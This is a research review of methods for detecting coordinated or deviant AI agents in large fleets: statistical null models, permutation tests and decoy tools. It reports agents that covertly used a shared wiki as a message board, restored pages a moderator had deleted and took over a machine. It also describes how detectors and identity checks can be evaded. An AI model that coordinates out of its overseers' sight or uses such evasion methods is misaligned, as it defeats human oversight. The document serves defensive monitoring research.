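Models from different companies share many mistakes, but related models share more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. Two closely related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, and copies with identical weights should agree at least as often.

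*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation would occur between any two forecasters, since both miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The models' training data may also have included some of the answers.

Copies can make the same choice even when they should choose at random. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) grouped four copies of a model and asked each to decide, without contact, whether to participate in an activity. The group did best if about a third of its members participated. If each agent had participated independently with probability 1/3, all four would have made the same choice in (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴, or 21%, of groups.

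Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random code with no bearing on the task. When all four agents received the same code, 91% of groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol were unanimous, as were 88% of those running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents apparently treated the code as a number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of its possible range. Without a code, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous only 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from its overall participation rate, so identical prompts alone weren't enough to cause the agreement.

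Agents with different codes could also make matching choices. Some systems start each identifier with its creation time, so codes created in the same millisecond begin with the same digits. Currently, those digits put the code near the bottom of the range, and 93–95% of agents that received such codes participated.

The original prompt didn't ask for a random choice. When Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction to choose at random and independently of the others, agents with a shared code were still unanimous in 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's, compared with the 18% and 40% expected by chance. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. Both models and a third then participated exactly when the number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers. An operator can therefore remove this source of likeness by having ordinary software supply the random numbers, which would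 also make any real coordination easier to see.

The effect can also occur between models from different companies. On 64 test codes, GPT-6 Sol and Google's models made the same choice 91–95% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. An outsider who saw agents from two companies acting alike could easily conclude that somebody was directing them.

### Campaigns among simulated accounts

Similarity between honest agents can hide a real campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this in *TeleTwin* with a simulation of Telegram, a messaging service with public channels. One language model played 100 channels, each based on a real channel's past posts. They then added channels that promoted an invented story and tried to find them with a detector that looks for posts with similar meanings published within six hours of each other.

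When the researchers mixed a campaign into real Telegram posts, the detector separated it perfectly from the ordinary channels (AUC 1.00), even though each campaign channel worded the story differently. In the simulation, its AUC on the same kind of campaign was only 0.58–0.61, and guessing would score 0.5. To catch 80% of the campaign channels there, it had to flag more than half of the 120 ordinary ones.

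The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which made the story harder to notice. But the larger problem was that the typical ordinary channel had a similarity score of 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times the 0.14 in the real data. The simulated channels at least had different descriptions, languages and writing samples, whereas instances of the coding fleet share a system prompt and would probably be even more alike.

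A second simulation helps separate the effect of shared instructions from the effect of teamwork. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) created a social network with 40 ordinary agents and ten told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. They measured how much the promoters overlapped in the posts they shared.

| What the ten promoters had | Similarity of shared posts | Similarity of wording |
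|---|---|---|
| A common goal | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| A common goal and a list of teammates | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| A common goal, a list of teammates and regular joint planning | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary agents, for comparison | 0.11 | 0.61–0.63 |

When the promoters planned jointly, their similarity in shared posts was 0.24 above that of ordinary agents, and the common goal alone accounted for 0.17 of this. The common goal also accounted for nearly all of the difference in wording. A detector would therefore mostly pick up the agents' instructions. These figures may slightly overstate the effect of the common goal, because even promoters without a list of teammates could see and share one another's posts.

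Instances in a fleet normally share a goal, so only the much smaller increase in similarity from teamwork would be suspicious to the operator. On a social network, the shared goal is itself the offence, because one party is posing as ten.

### Measuring likeness beyond shared causes

The operator therefore needs a null model that includes the causes honest instances share. Pacheco and colleagues suggested testing links by randomly shuffling which accounts used which items, but left this to future work. In a fleet, the operator has to shuffle only within a peer group, or the effects of a common task will look like evidence of contact.

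Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 coding agents are upgrading the same library. There are 100 files that might be relevant, each upgrading agent opens about 30 of them, and no other agent opens any. If p is the share of instances that open a given file, two independent instances both open it with probability p². Over all the files,

expected number of files in common = the sum of p² over all files.

Across the whole fleet, p is 3% for each file, so two instances should have 100 × 0.03², or 0.09, files in common on average. Among the upgrading agents, p is 30%, so two of them should have nine in common. Using the fleet-wide rate would therefore make an ordinary pair of upgrading agents look like conspirators, even though their overlap is normal for their group.

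Some files are more popular than others and some instances do more work, so the expected overlap is usually easier to estimate by shuffling than to calculate. The operator can swap file openings between instances in the same peer group, keeping the number of files each instance opened and the number of instances that opened each file. Any remaining overlap is due to chance and to what the group shares. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how much overlap to expect.

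Shuffling works only if the peer group captures the important shared causes. An operator who didn't know about the identifiers in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment would have expected about 20% of groups to be unanimous, seen about 90%, and suspected contact. In such cases, a replay gives a better baseline: the operator gives the same inputs to isolated copies and measures how often they agree. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated unchanged prompts, the agents gave their previous answers 91–96% of the time, compared with 54–57% expected from independent choices. The groups clearly didn't need contact to be unanimous. Replays cost money, so they make more sense for checking a suspicious group than for screening a whole fleet.

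Like any comparison with peers, shuffling also misses misconduct that the whole group shares.

### Coincidences among millions of pairs

A fleet of n instances has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 instances form about 50 million pairs. If the operator flags every coincidence that an honest pair has a one-in-a-million chance of producing, about 50 honest pairs will be flagged. The full fleet of 100,000 has about five billion pairs, so about 5,000 would be flagged.

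The library upgrade shows how strong a coincidence has to be to suggest coordination. If each agent chooses its files independently, and the average pair shares nine, a particular pair has about a two-in-a-million chance of sharing 25 or more. Yet among 10,000 upgrading agents, about 100 pairs should overlap that much by chance.

In the coding fleet, a single instance had to score about 4.8 standard deviations above average to stand out, based on the formula for the highest score expected by chance. The fleet has about 5 billion pairs of instances, so the same formula gives a threshold of √(2 ln 5,000,000,000), or about 6.7 standard deviations, for a single pair.

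Groups of matching instances are better evidence of coordination than pairs. With 10,000 instances and a one-in-a-million threshold, chance should produce a chain of three, in which A matches B and B matches C, about once in every two searches. A trio in which all three match one another should occur about once in six million searches. The operator can therefore ignore isolated pairs and look for tightly connected groups. However, this calculation assumes coincidences are unrelated. If the null model leaves out a shared cause, such as a server failure that made hundreds of instances retry at once, the data will contain many tightly connected groups even without coordination.

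Operators can also make fewer comparisons. SynchroTrap compares accounts only if they acted on the same object or from the same IP address. A fleet operator could likewise compare only instances that share a rare resource, such as an unfamiliar outside server.

### When the shared input comes from another instance

A file that many instances read may be an innocent common cause of their similar behavior, or it may be how they are communicating, so it matters who wrote it. If the operator counts OpenAI's improvised message board as just another shared input, the null model will attribute everything the agents did because of it to a common cause rather than to coordination.

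Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small experiment, reported in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents a short arithmetic task each and access to a note store. The prompts described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four agents shared it. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem, in which each agent had to add up the digits of its own number. In one run, the sums were 34 and 39. Both agents had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, which neither could calculate alone.

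The two GPT-6 Astra agents nearly always succeeded. Each saved its half, looked at the store again, found the other half and used it. Two researchers from the same group built the experiment separately, without sharing code. Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store instead, they never succeeded. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the agents exchanged the halves through the store.

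The behaviour depended on an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that instruction, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to one of 50, in both versions. The behaviour also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read one another's entries in every valid run of the main experiment, while Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never did so in 100 runs. An operator therefore can't assume that a fleet will behave the same way after a change of model or a small edit to the prompt.

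A log of who read whose entries is useful, but it can mislead when the agents are copies. In the same run, the other two agents were each working out the eighth term of a different sequence, and both saved their result as "eighth_term", so the second result replaced the first. One agent then read back 77 instead of its own 52, noticed that it was wrong, and submitted 52 anyway. The log shows one agent reading another's note, but this happened only because the two copies had chosen the same name.

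To rule out such accidents, the operator can replay the run without the entry and check whether the reader's behaviour changes. Preventing the contact is simpler. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating agents' stores, giving each agent its own set of names, and logging access.

### A statistical test of the German wiki

The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in the spring provides a test on real data. The wiki's investigators published records containing 14,591 page edits and 3,103 labelled names. Murtuza (2026) analysed these records in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, with 13,692 edits remaining after cleaning.

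Murtuza first tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time, by counting pairs of edits that two different agents made to one page within 24 hours of each other. A permutation test then shuffled the agents' names among the edits many times and repeated the count after each shuffle. If the real count is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, the agents were probably not editing independently.

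The first attempt seemed to show that. All 2,286,667 pairs were by different agents, with a p-value of 0.0005. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null model is true. But the program had removed every pair by the same agent before the test began, so the real names were bound to score 100%, while shuffling the names put some pairs under one name. The test would have found "coordination" in any data. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of pairs by different agents equalled the total.

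The p-value also did not measure how strong the evidence was, because a test with 2,000 shuffles cannot give a value below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

The corrected test selected pairs without using the names. It covered 606 agents with at least five edits and left out eight general pages, such as the front page, which nearly every visitor edited.

| Version of the test | Pairs of edits | Pairs by different agents | p-value |
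|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2,286,667 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| Corrected, without the general pages | 27,162 | 88.55% | 0.001 |
| Corrected, with the general pages | 556,513 | 95.17% | Not reported |

The corrected result is also significant, but in the opposite direction. There were 24,052 pairs by different agents, fewer than chance would produce. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on, as people do. The direction was the same whether Murtuza required at least one, three, five or ten edits per agent.

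This doesn't rule out coordination, because the test had almost no chance of detecting it. If 606 agents had all made the same number of edits, shuffling the names would make about 99.8% of pairs cross-agent. Coordination could have raised that figure by at most 0.2 percentage points, while ordinary editing sessions could have lowered it a lot. The names also don't reliably show which instance made an edit.

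The text of the edits revealed much more. Murtuza first searched for general words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 edits. After reading samples, Murtuza saw that the agents had their own vocabulary. The word "relay" alone appeared in 2,868 edits. Agents signed their posts, cited question rounds by number and asked for updates, as in "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort." A new search using this vocabulary found such messages in 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total.

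That percentage is probably about right. Murtuza checked 132 of the matches, and each contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This makes accidental matches less likely, but it doesn't show how many messages the search missed.

Timing failed here partly because an agent that reads an answer on a message board and leaves makes no edit, so the records could contain only one side of the most useful exchanges. An operator who can log reads as well as edits would have much better evidence.

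Murtuza also found 62 edits, made under 53 different names, that restored pages the moderator had deleted. These may have been an organised campaign, but copies with the same task and the same missing page could each have decided to restore it, so the number of names alone doesn't show whether they coordinated. On average, pages had 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before. Murtuza takes this as a sign that deletion discouraged the agents, but some decline would be likely anyway, because the moderator presumably deleted pages that had just been busy.

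### Four accounts on Moltbook

On Moltbook, the timing of comments revealed coordination that their text did not. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total, almost all of them on 5 February. At least two of the four had commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute.

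Li didn't compare these gaps with a null model, and a shared habit could have brought the accounts together. All four mostly commented on new posts with few votes, on average about 12 minutes after the post appeared. A rough calculation suggests that this habit isn't enough to explain the gaps. If two accounts each commented at a random moment in a post's first 24 minutes, their average delay would also be 12 minutes, but their median gap would be about seven minutes, far longer than the 12-second gap. Two unrelated programs that checked for new posts on the same schedule could still produce such a short gap, so evidence about who controlled the accounts would help.

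A comparison of wording would have missed the four accounts, because their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. The average similarity between comments from the same account was 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the rest of the site. Li suggests that the accounts' operator used different prompts. Neither wording nor timing is reliable alone, so a fleet operator should test both and allow for the extra comparisons.

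### What a lone deviant leaves behind

An instance that steals passwords on its own creates no suspicious link in a similarity network. It may even have fewer links than its peers, because it spends some of its time on something they aren't doing. Having fewer links is a reason to compare it with its peer group, but it isn't evidence of coordination.

These methods would detect the ten deviant coding agents only if the agents shared something unusual, such as an unfamiliar server or an odd command that they all ran within minutes of each other. If ten instances with unrelated tasks all share such a trait, they form 45 linked pairs, which is far less likely than a single linked pair.

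A lone deviant can also reveal itself by trying to influence other instances. It might leave instructions in a shared store, as OpenAI's agents did, or send them in a message. Instances that follow those instructions may then form a group that stands out from the fleet. The original deviant and the instances it persuaded may behave in the same way, so the operator would still have to trace the instructions back through the logs to find out which instance started it.

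## How well does detection hold up against deliberate evasion?

Detectors that measure behaviour often fail against an opponent who knows what they measure. In several experiments, detection fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. But to evade these detectors, an instance has to act like its peers in every measured respect, which limits the harm it can do in those respects. Signals that the instance can't influence, such as a gateway's own log, are harder to evade, though few researchers have tested them against a determined opponent.

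### Lessons from social bots

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) covers three groups of Twitter bots that imitated people unusually well. Almost 1,000 of them supported a candidate for mayor of Rome. These accounts had stolen photos and thousands of followers, and they posted a few harmless things a day, such as quotations and songs. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, they all reposted it within minutes.

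The researchers later checked which accounts Twitter had removed.

| Type of account | Still active | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| New bots (three groups) | 95.2%, 96.1% and 99.6% | 4.6%, 3.8% and 0% |
| Older bots from an earlier study | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Older bots that posted scam links | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Purchased fake followers | 25.4% | 73.5% |

The new bots survived about as well as real people. Human judges and published detectors couldn't identify them accurately either. The researchers had found them by comparing every account with all the others instead of judging each one alone.

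Bots can also evade that kind of comparison. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) simulated how bots might evolve to escape digital DNA, a detection method that looks for long sequences of actions shared by many accounts. Its program randomly changed groups of bots, kept the groups whose shared sequences looked most like those of real people, and repeated the process. Up to 79% of the evolved bots evaded one of the three detectors tested. However, these bots were only strings of letters representing posts, replies and reposts, so the simulation didn't show that working bot accounts with the same habits could still sell or promote anything.

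Both studies are out of date because they predate language models that can write a different post for every account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe a later project, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet run by language models. Their own tests, which added invented campaigns to real Telegram posts, show that a campaign's operator can now evade two kinds of detector with no extra work. A detector for identical text was perfect on copied posts, but its AUC fell to 0.36–0.53 when each channel used its own wording (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC of a detector for simultaneous posting fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.42–0.54 when the posts were spread over several hours.

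### The blind spot around honest messages

Detectors that read agents' messages have a blind spot that follows from simple mathematics. They turn each message into an embedding, give it a score, and accept it if the score is zero or more. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, assume that every honest message scores at least γ, called the margin, and that the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings. A message at distance d from an honest one must then score at least

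γ − L × d.

A message at distance d scores at least γ − Ld. This is zero or more whenever d is at most γ/L, so the detector accepts every message within that radius. If γ is 0.5 and L is 2, the radius is 0.25. A message at distance 0.2 then scores at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 and passes, whatever instructions it contains.

A designer can shrink the radius only by reducing the margin or increasing L, and both make the detector easier to trigger. A smaller margin puts honest messages closer to the threshold, so slightly odd ones are more likely to set off false alarms. A larger L lets the score react more strongly to harmless changes in wording. Training on blatant attacks tends to enlarge the radius, because those attacks are so far from any honest message that the detector can separate them without drawing a tight boundary.

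The theorem doesn't prove that a harmful message exists inside the radius. To test whether one can, Zhang, Zheng and Chen attacked groups of agents that were discussing questions. Some attackers kept their messages close to honest ones, and others encouraged honest agents to disagree so that the honest messages spread out. In the most closely matched attack, the average distance between hostile and honest messages was 0.156, compared with 0.236 in a blatant attack. Honest agents who disagreed were 0.162 apart. A detector strict enough to flag these attackers by distance would therefore flag a lot of honest disagreement too.

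The researchers also tried token-level confidence, which measures how sure the model was of each token as it wrote a message. The table shows how well each signal separated attackers from honest agents when nobody removed any messages. The scores appear to be AUC values.

| Round of discussion | Embeddings, blatant attack | Embeddings, subtle attacks | Confidence, blatant attack | Confidence, subtle attacks |
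|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

In the first round, using confidence recovered about two thirds of the detection performance that the embeddings had lost. By the third round, confidence was also nearly useless because honest agents had begun to repeat what the attackers wrote. Withholding low-confidence messages from the start slowed this repetition and kept the third-round figure at 0.75.

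The effect on the groups' answers was similar. Groups running a small Llama model answered 65% of general-knowledge questions correctly without an attack and 39% under the subtle attacks with no defence. G-Safeguard left accuracy at 39%, GUARDIAN lowered it to 33%, and filtering by confidence raised it to 53%.

Confidence scores may become less reliable once attackers know about them, because these attacks targeted embeddings. The scores also measure uncertainty rather than honesty, so they could flag an honest coding agent that is unsure how to fix a difficult fault and miss a compromised one that is certain which password to copy.

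### Imitating a fingerprint

An impostor can try to copy the fingerprint of the model it replaces. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained small models to pass as larger ones from the same family, using three kinds of identity check and three pairs of models.

| Identity check | Small model passed before training | After training | Genuine large model passed |
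|---|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen to reveal identity | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| Classifier of writing style | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Model Equality Testing | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

Imitating a model from another family was harder. Impostors that tried this passed the first check in at most 6% of trials and the third in 7% or 33%, but passed the style classifier in more than 95%.

A small adjustment to a weaker model provably can't make it match a stronger one on every possible input. But a real check uses a limited set of questions and often a simple classifier, so an impostor only has to match the original in ways the check can detect. The impostors in the experiment were trained for the right kind of question without seeing the exact test questions. An operator should therefore vary the questions as well as keep them secret.

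Passing the check didn't make the small models more capable. One that passed the first check 95% of the time solved 9% of a set of school maths problems, while the model it imitated solved 50%. Difficult tasks could expose a less capable impostor, but not one at least as capable as the original. All the models in these experiments were small and fairly old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

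Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR, their identity check for coding agents, against milder manipulation on six models. Instructions that hid or changed a model's stated identity left accuracy at 100% in one harness and reduced it from 97% to 92% in another. Changing the form of the final answer had no effect. They didn't test a model trained to imitate another's coding habits, which would be much harder to identify.

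A compromised instance doesn't need any of this, because it already has the right fingerprint.

### What evasion costs

Suppose honest coding agents each open one password file a day, and each of the ten deviant instances opens 50. Over 30 days, the deviants could take 15,000 passwords. If they have to match their peers, they can take only 300, plus the small excess that the square-root law allows. Monitoring this one feature therefore reduces the theft by about 98%, even if it catches none of them.

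Losing 300 passwords could still be a disaster. The limit also applies only to what the operator measures. If nobody records where a file's contents go, an instance can open its usual one file a day and send the password in it anywhere.

In the discussion-group experiments, subtle attackers were much harder to detect than blatant ones but did about 40% less damage. Blatant attackers reduced the accuracy of undefended groups from 65% to 21%, while subtle ones reduced it to 37–40%.

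Antonakaki and Ioannidis found a similar trade-off on Telegram. They tested a detector that compared the meaning of posts. When each channel in a campaign promoted the story four times a day, at least 87% of the channels the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. When the channels cut their output by three quarters, promoting vaguer stories once a day, that share fell to 3–10%. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging 17% of genuine channels, compared with at most 0.3% for the campaigns that posted four times a day.

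The campaigns lost nothing by changing the wording or timing of their posts, but posting less hurt them a lot. Similarly, a deviant instance can change its writing style or the pauses between its actions and still steal just as much, so a fleet operator should prefer to measure things the harm requires, such as access to passwords or data sent to new servers.

### Why a high score against a fixed attack can mislead

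A test with a fixed set of attacks measures a detector's average performance against those attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the detector handles worst. Suppose a detector always catches 99 out of 100 attack methods and always misses the other one. It catches 99% of attacks in a test that uses each method once, but none from an attacker who has found the method it misses and uses only that.

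*AgentShield* cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who knew which defence they faced bypassed all 12 systems tested, with success rates above 90%. Those systems were designed to prevent attacks on language models, so the result may not apply exactly to detectors. But there is little reason to expect a detector to do better if an attacker can practise against it.

Practice is especially useful to someone attacking a fleet. Anyone who can buy access to the coding agent can experiment on their own instance, and what works there will probably work on the other 99,999. But failed attempts may leave evidence in that customer's transcripts, giving the operator a chance to detect the attacker before the real attack.

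A convincing test would let the attacker see the defence, learn from failures and try again. The results should also include how many attacks made an agent misbehave, because an attack that the agent refused shouldn't count as a success for the detector.

### Tying behaviour to identity

One way to counter evasion is to check whether behaviour fits the particular program that produced it, instead of whether it looks normal in general. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An et al., 2026) does this for ordinary computer programs. It uses operating system logs to map how programs, files and network connections interact. From a period without attacks, it learns a typical pattern for each name and a boundary that contains about 98% of the normal examples. It raises an alarm if a program's behaviour falls outside its own boundary or looks more like that of a different program, as when a web server behaves like a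 file-search tool.

Yan and colleagues tested ProvAgent against mimicry, in which an attacker surrounds malicious activity with harmless activity. Mimicry had fooled several earlier detectors, but ProvAgent's performance stayed about the same. They explain that when a program borrows harmless activity from other programs, its behavior matches its own identity even less.

This result is promising, but the test used one dataset and a published attack built for other detectors. It didn't include an attacker who chose harmless activity to suit the compromised program's identity. Even without mimicry, performance on this dataset was modest. ProvAgent's first stage found 19 malicious items, missed 53 and raised 1,941 false alarms, so its precision was about 1%. In a second stage, language models investigate the alarms, remove false ones and find some of the missed items.

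Most of the false alarms came from different programs with nearly identical low-level behaviour. In a fleet, every instance is the same program, so the operator would have to identify each one by its assigned role instead of its program name. An instance assigned to fix a web page would then stand out if it behaved like a security auditor, but a compromised auditor that opened password files would not.

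The system also needs a baseline period that is free of attacks, which an operator who already suspects a compromise may not have.

### Decoy tools

*AgentShield* adds traps to an agent's tools. It has three layers:

- fake tools that no legitimate task requires
- fake passwords and other credentials
- lists of approved values, such as the bank accounts to which an agent may send money.

An agent that follows hostile instructions may call a fake tool, use a fake credential or enter a value that isn't on a list. In the main test, the system detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs.

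For the adaptive test, the researchers wrote 48 attacks for three imagined kinds of attacker. The first knew only that some defence existed, the second knew the names of the fake tools, and the third knew how all three layers worked. The researchers planned 1,728 runs, trying each attack three times in each of three languages on each of four models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Detected | Evaded detection |
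|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None to detect | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

No attack evaded detection on the two commercial models, but only 43 attacks succeeded, all on GPT-4o-mini. Even if those were independent, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 7%. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks evaded detection.

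The adaptive attacks may not have been very good at evading detection. All 43 were caught, whereas 12 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini went undetected in the main test. If the adaptive attacks had been equally likely to escape, the chance of catching all 43 would have been only about 1.5%. One published example tells the agent to run a fake tool, which makes little attempt at evasion. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand, used a single set of simulated tasks, and plan to try automatically generated attacks later.

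Decoys could still suit the coding fleet well, because coding agents browse files all the time. In the standard tests, the decoys never triggered because the agents didn't browse files, but they did catch attacks aimed at stealing credentials. An operator could put a different fake password in each instance's workspace, so that any attempt to use one would also identify the instance that leaked it.

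The fake password could also cause false alarms, since an honest security auditor might find it and report it. The 485 clean runs don't establish how often this would happen, because they are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%, or about 790 false alarms each time the whole fleet completes one task. The operator should probably count only attempts to use the password or send it outside, and set the auditors' reporting system to ignore the fake password.

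### Retraining on evasive behaviour

Developers can also train a detector on attempts to evade it. In 2019, Cresci and colleagues suggested using evolved bots to improve detectors before real bots like them appeared. The browser experiments gave this idea some support, since a classifier retrained on traces with added delays recovered most of its accuracy.

*AgentShield* gets labelled examples without asking people to review transcripts. It used runs that had triggered a fake tool, planted as a trap, to train a second detector that looks at the agent's general pattern of tool use. This detector had an F1 score of 0.99 on models it hadn't been trained on. But the test included only compromises that had triggered a trap, so it doesn't show how well the detector finds an agent that avoids every trap.

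Evaders can retrain too. When Zhang, Li and Wang combined training for all three identity checks in one small model, the impostor passed them 86%, 55% and 17% of the time. Those rates were only 4 to 9 percentage points lower than the 95%, 59% and 23% it achieved when trained for one check at a time. None of these experiments let both sides keep adapting, so it isn't clear which would be ahead after several rounds.

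Retraining can also make a fleet's detector worse if the new examples of normal behaviour include behaviour from deviant instances that have already evaded it. The same contamination can spoil a prototype.

### Signals outside the agent's control

An instance can choose its words and the order of its actions, but it can't easily change what a separate gateway records about them. In the main *AgentShield* test on GPT-4o-mini, the lists of approved values raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. An attacker who knows about a list of approved accounts can still send payments only to those accounts.

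Such rules need careful maintenance. All seven evasions on the open models came from two gaps in the lists' coverage: a difference in formatting and a field nobody checked. Both are easy to fix once found, but an operator with hundreds of tools will probably have others.

Replaying an agent's actions gives another signal that the original instance can't edit. MELON, a system that *AgentShield* describes, runs the agent a second time without some of the important data and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. This exposes most attacks, but it doubles the computation and has a false-alarm rate of 9.28%. Running MELON once on every coding agent would raise more than 9,000 false alarms, so it would make more sense as a second check on instances already under suspicion.

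Detection also requires records that the agent can't tamper with. Yan and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the operating system or its logs. That assumption may be reasonable for many programs, but not for agents as capable as the ones that took over an underlying machine at OpenAI in July.

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions isn't enough to detect misuse that breaks no rules. An agent that emails stolen data to an approved contact would pass all three of *AgentShield*'s layers. To catch it, the operator would have to check whether the customer's task called for the email, as well as whether the recipient was approved.
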